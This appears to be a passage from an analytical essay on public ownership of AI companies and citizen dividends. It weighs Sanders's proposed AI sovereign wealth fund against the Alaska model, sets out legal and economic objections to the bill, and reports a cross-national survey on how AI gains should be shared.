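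The fund also shows that a legislature can keep a dividend small by spending most of the money on other things. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2021), which manages the fund, welcomed a 2018 law that ties the yearly withdrawal to a percentage of the fund's market value, because a rule keeps the fund from shrinking. But the law doesn't set how much of the withdrawal must go to residents. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaskan fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 people. Five percent of that would be $6,000 each, six times the 2025 dividend. Most of the withdrawal pays for public services instead. Sanders's bill would also let Congress choose each year how to divide the money between cash payments and services such as health care, education and housing. If Congress divided it as Alaska did, each American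 would get about $170.

### Objections to public ownership

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, granted the point about shared knowledge but opposed public ownership. These positions are consistent, since Sacks and Sanders can agree about where the training text came from and disagree about whether a company's use of it makes the public a part-owner of that company.

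The most direct objection to Sanders's tax is that it would be expropriation. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and Axios doubted that the bill would survive a challenge. Sanders calls the charge an excise tax because Congress has broad powers to tax, but a tax that a company can pay only by giving up half its equity looks much like a taking. To answer this, Sanders has to argue that the public already had a right to the value. His word "stolen" is too strong, since Judge Alsup had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Vallentyne's view that people may hold their wealth subject to conditions from the start is a more moderate answer, but it justifies the bill only if half is a sensible rate.

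Axios also asked whether the tax would take from the ordinary Americans it aims to help, because their pension funds own shares in these companies. The $14 trillion in shares comes to about $41,000 for each American. Someone with less than that in AI companies, directly or through a pension, would gain overall from an equal dividend, and someone with more would lose. Because share ownership is very unequal, most people would gain, provided the fund could pay out 5 percent a year.

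Weaker investment is a more serious problem. Suppose investors put $10 million into a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of giving them a stake worth $200 million. On average they can expect $20 million. If the government took half of a successful company, they could expect only $10 million, which returns their money but pays them nothing for the risk or the wait. A truly one-time tax could not discourage investments already made, but under Sanders's bill every new company would owe the tax when it crossed the $200 million line.

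The bill would also penalise companies for raising money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number. If a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, sold $10 billion of new shares, it would then be worth $110 billion. The fund would own $55 billion of it and the new investors $10 billion. The earlier private shareholders would be left with $45 billion instead of $50 billion, a loss of half the amount raised. Borrowing would not cause this loss, so companies would borrow more and become more likely to go bankrupt.

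Other critics told The Center Square, a news site, that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive the business abroad. Sanders anticipated part of this objection. A company that moved its headquarters would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. These rules would not cover a company founded in another country.

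DeHaven's main complaint is that the government cannot be neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. A dividend would give voters the same conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by a fifth, each recipient would lose about $200 a year. Sanders tries to prevent this by allowing the government's directors to act against a company's financial interests, but that makes the shares a worse source of dividends.

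The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, adds that the same commission would have directors on the boards of competing companies, which American competition law forbids for ordinary directors because it makes collusion easy. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors, but it gives all the commission's directors the same goals, and the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the prohibition.

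DeHaven makes these objections to government ownership against both the left and the Trump administration, which has acquired stakes in steel, rare-earth and chip companies. Trump said in June 2026 that pieces of AI companies "could be given to the American public".

### What people in 64 countries thought

Trump spoke of the size of the fortunes, and Sanders spoke of who wrote the text. The best evidence so far of which reasons persuade the public is a survey that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with the Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing gains from AI. Paid participants recruited through the website Prolific answered set questions, wrote their own reasons, and voted on each other's. The organisers describe the survey as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll, and it reached an average of only 16 people in each country.

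Shared human knowledge was a more popular reason than lost jobs in every income group, but not in every region. In Europe lost jobs led by 41 percent to 39, too close to mean much in a sample this small. In the Middle East and North Africa half of the participants chose lost jobs, perhaps because so many young people there are out of work. The question was why the benefits should be shared, so we can learn little from the answers about how many people think companies owe nothing.

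Survey evidence of this kind bears on legitimacy, meaning whether people would accept a policy as fair. A government that justified a dividend by pointing to shared knowledge would probably meet less resistance than one that told people they were unpaid data workers, a reason few participants chose. But popularity does not make an argument sound. In the same survey, 38 percent agreed and 28 percent disagreed that AI would make better decisions than their elected government about how AI affects their lives, which does not prove that it would.

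Accepting the shared-knowledge reason did not lead most participants to want a dividend. Asked to choose between a society that guarantees everyone a job with shorter hours and one that guarantees everyone an income, 52 percent chose jobs and 39 percent chose income. When asked what their own community should get if AI automates many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services, such as health care and education, and only 10 percent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 percent wanted cash sent straight to people and 9 percent preferred government grants or better services.

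The organisers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. The wording may also have mattered, since one question was about the participants' own communities and the other was about a distant fund that would have to send money through an intermediary. Schneier and Raghavan's proposal for equal cheques would satisfy the people who wanted cash. Those who wanted services would do better under Sanders's bill, if they trusted Congress to choose the services.
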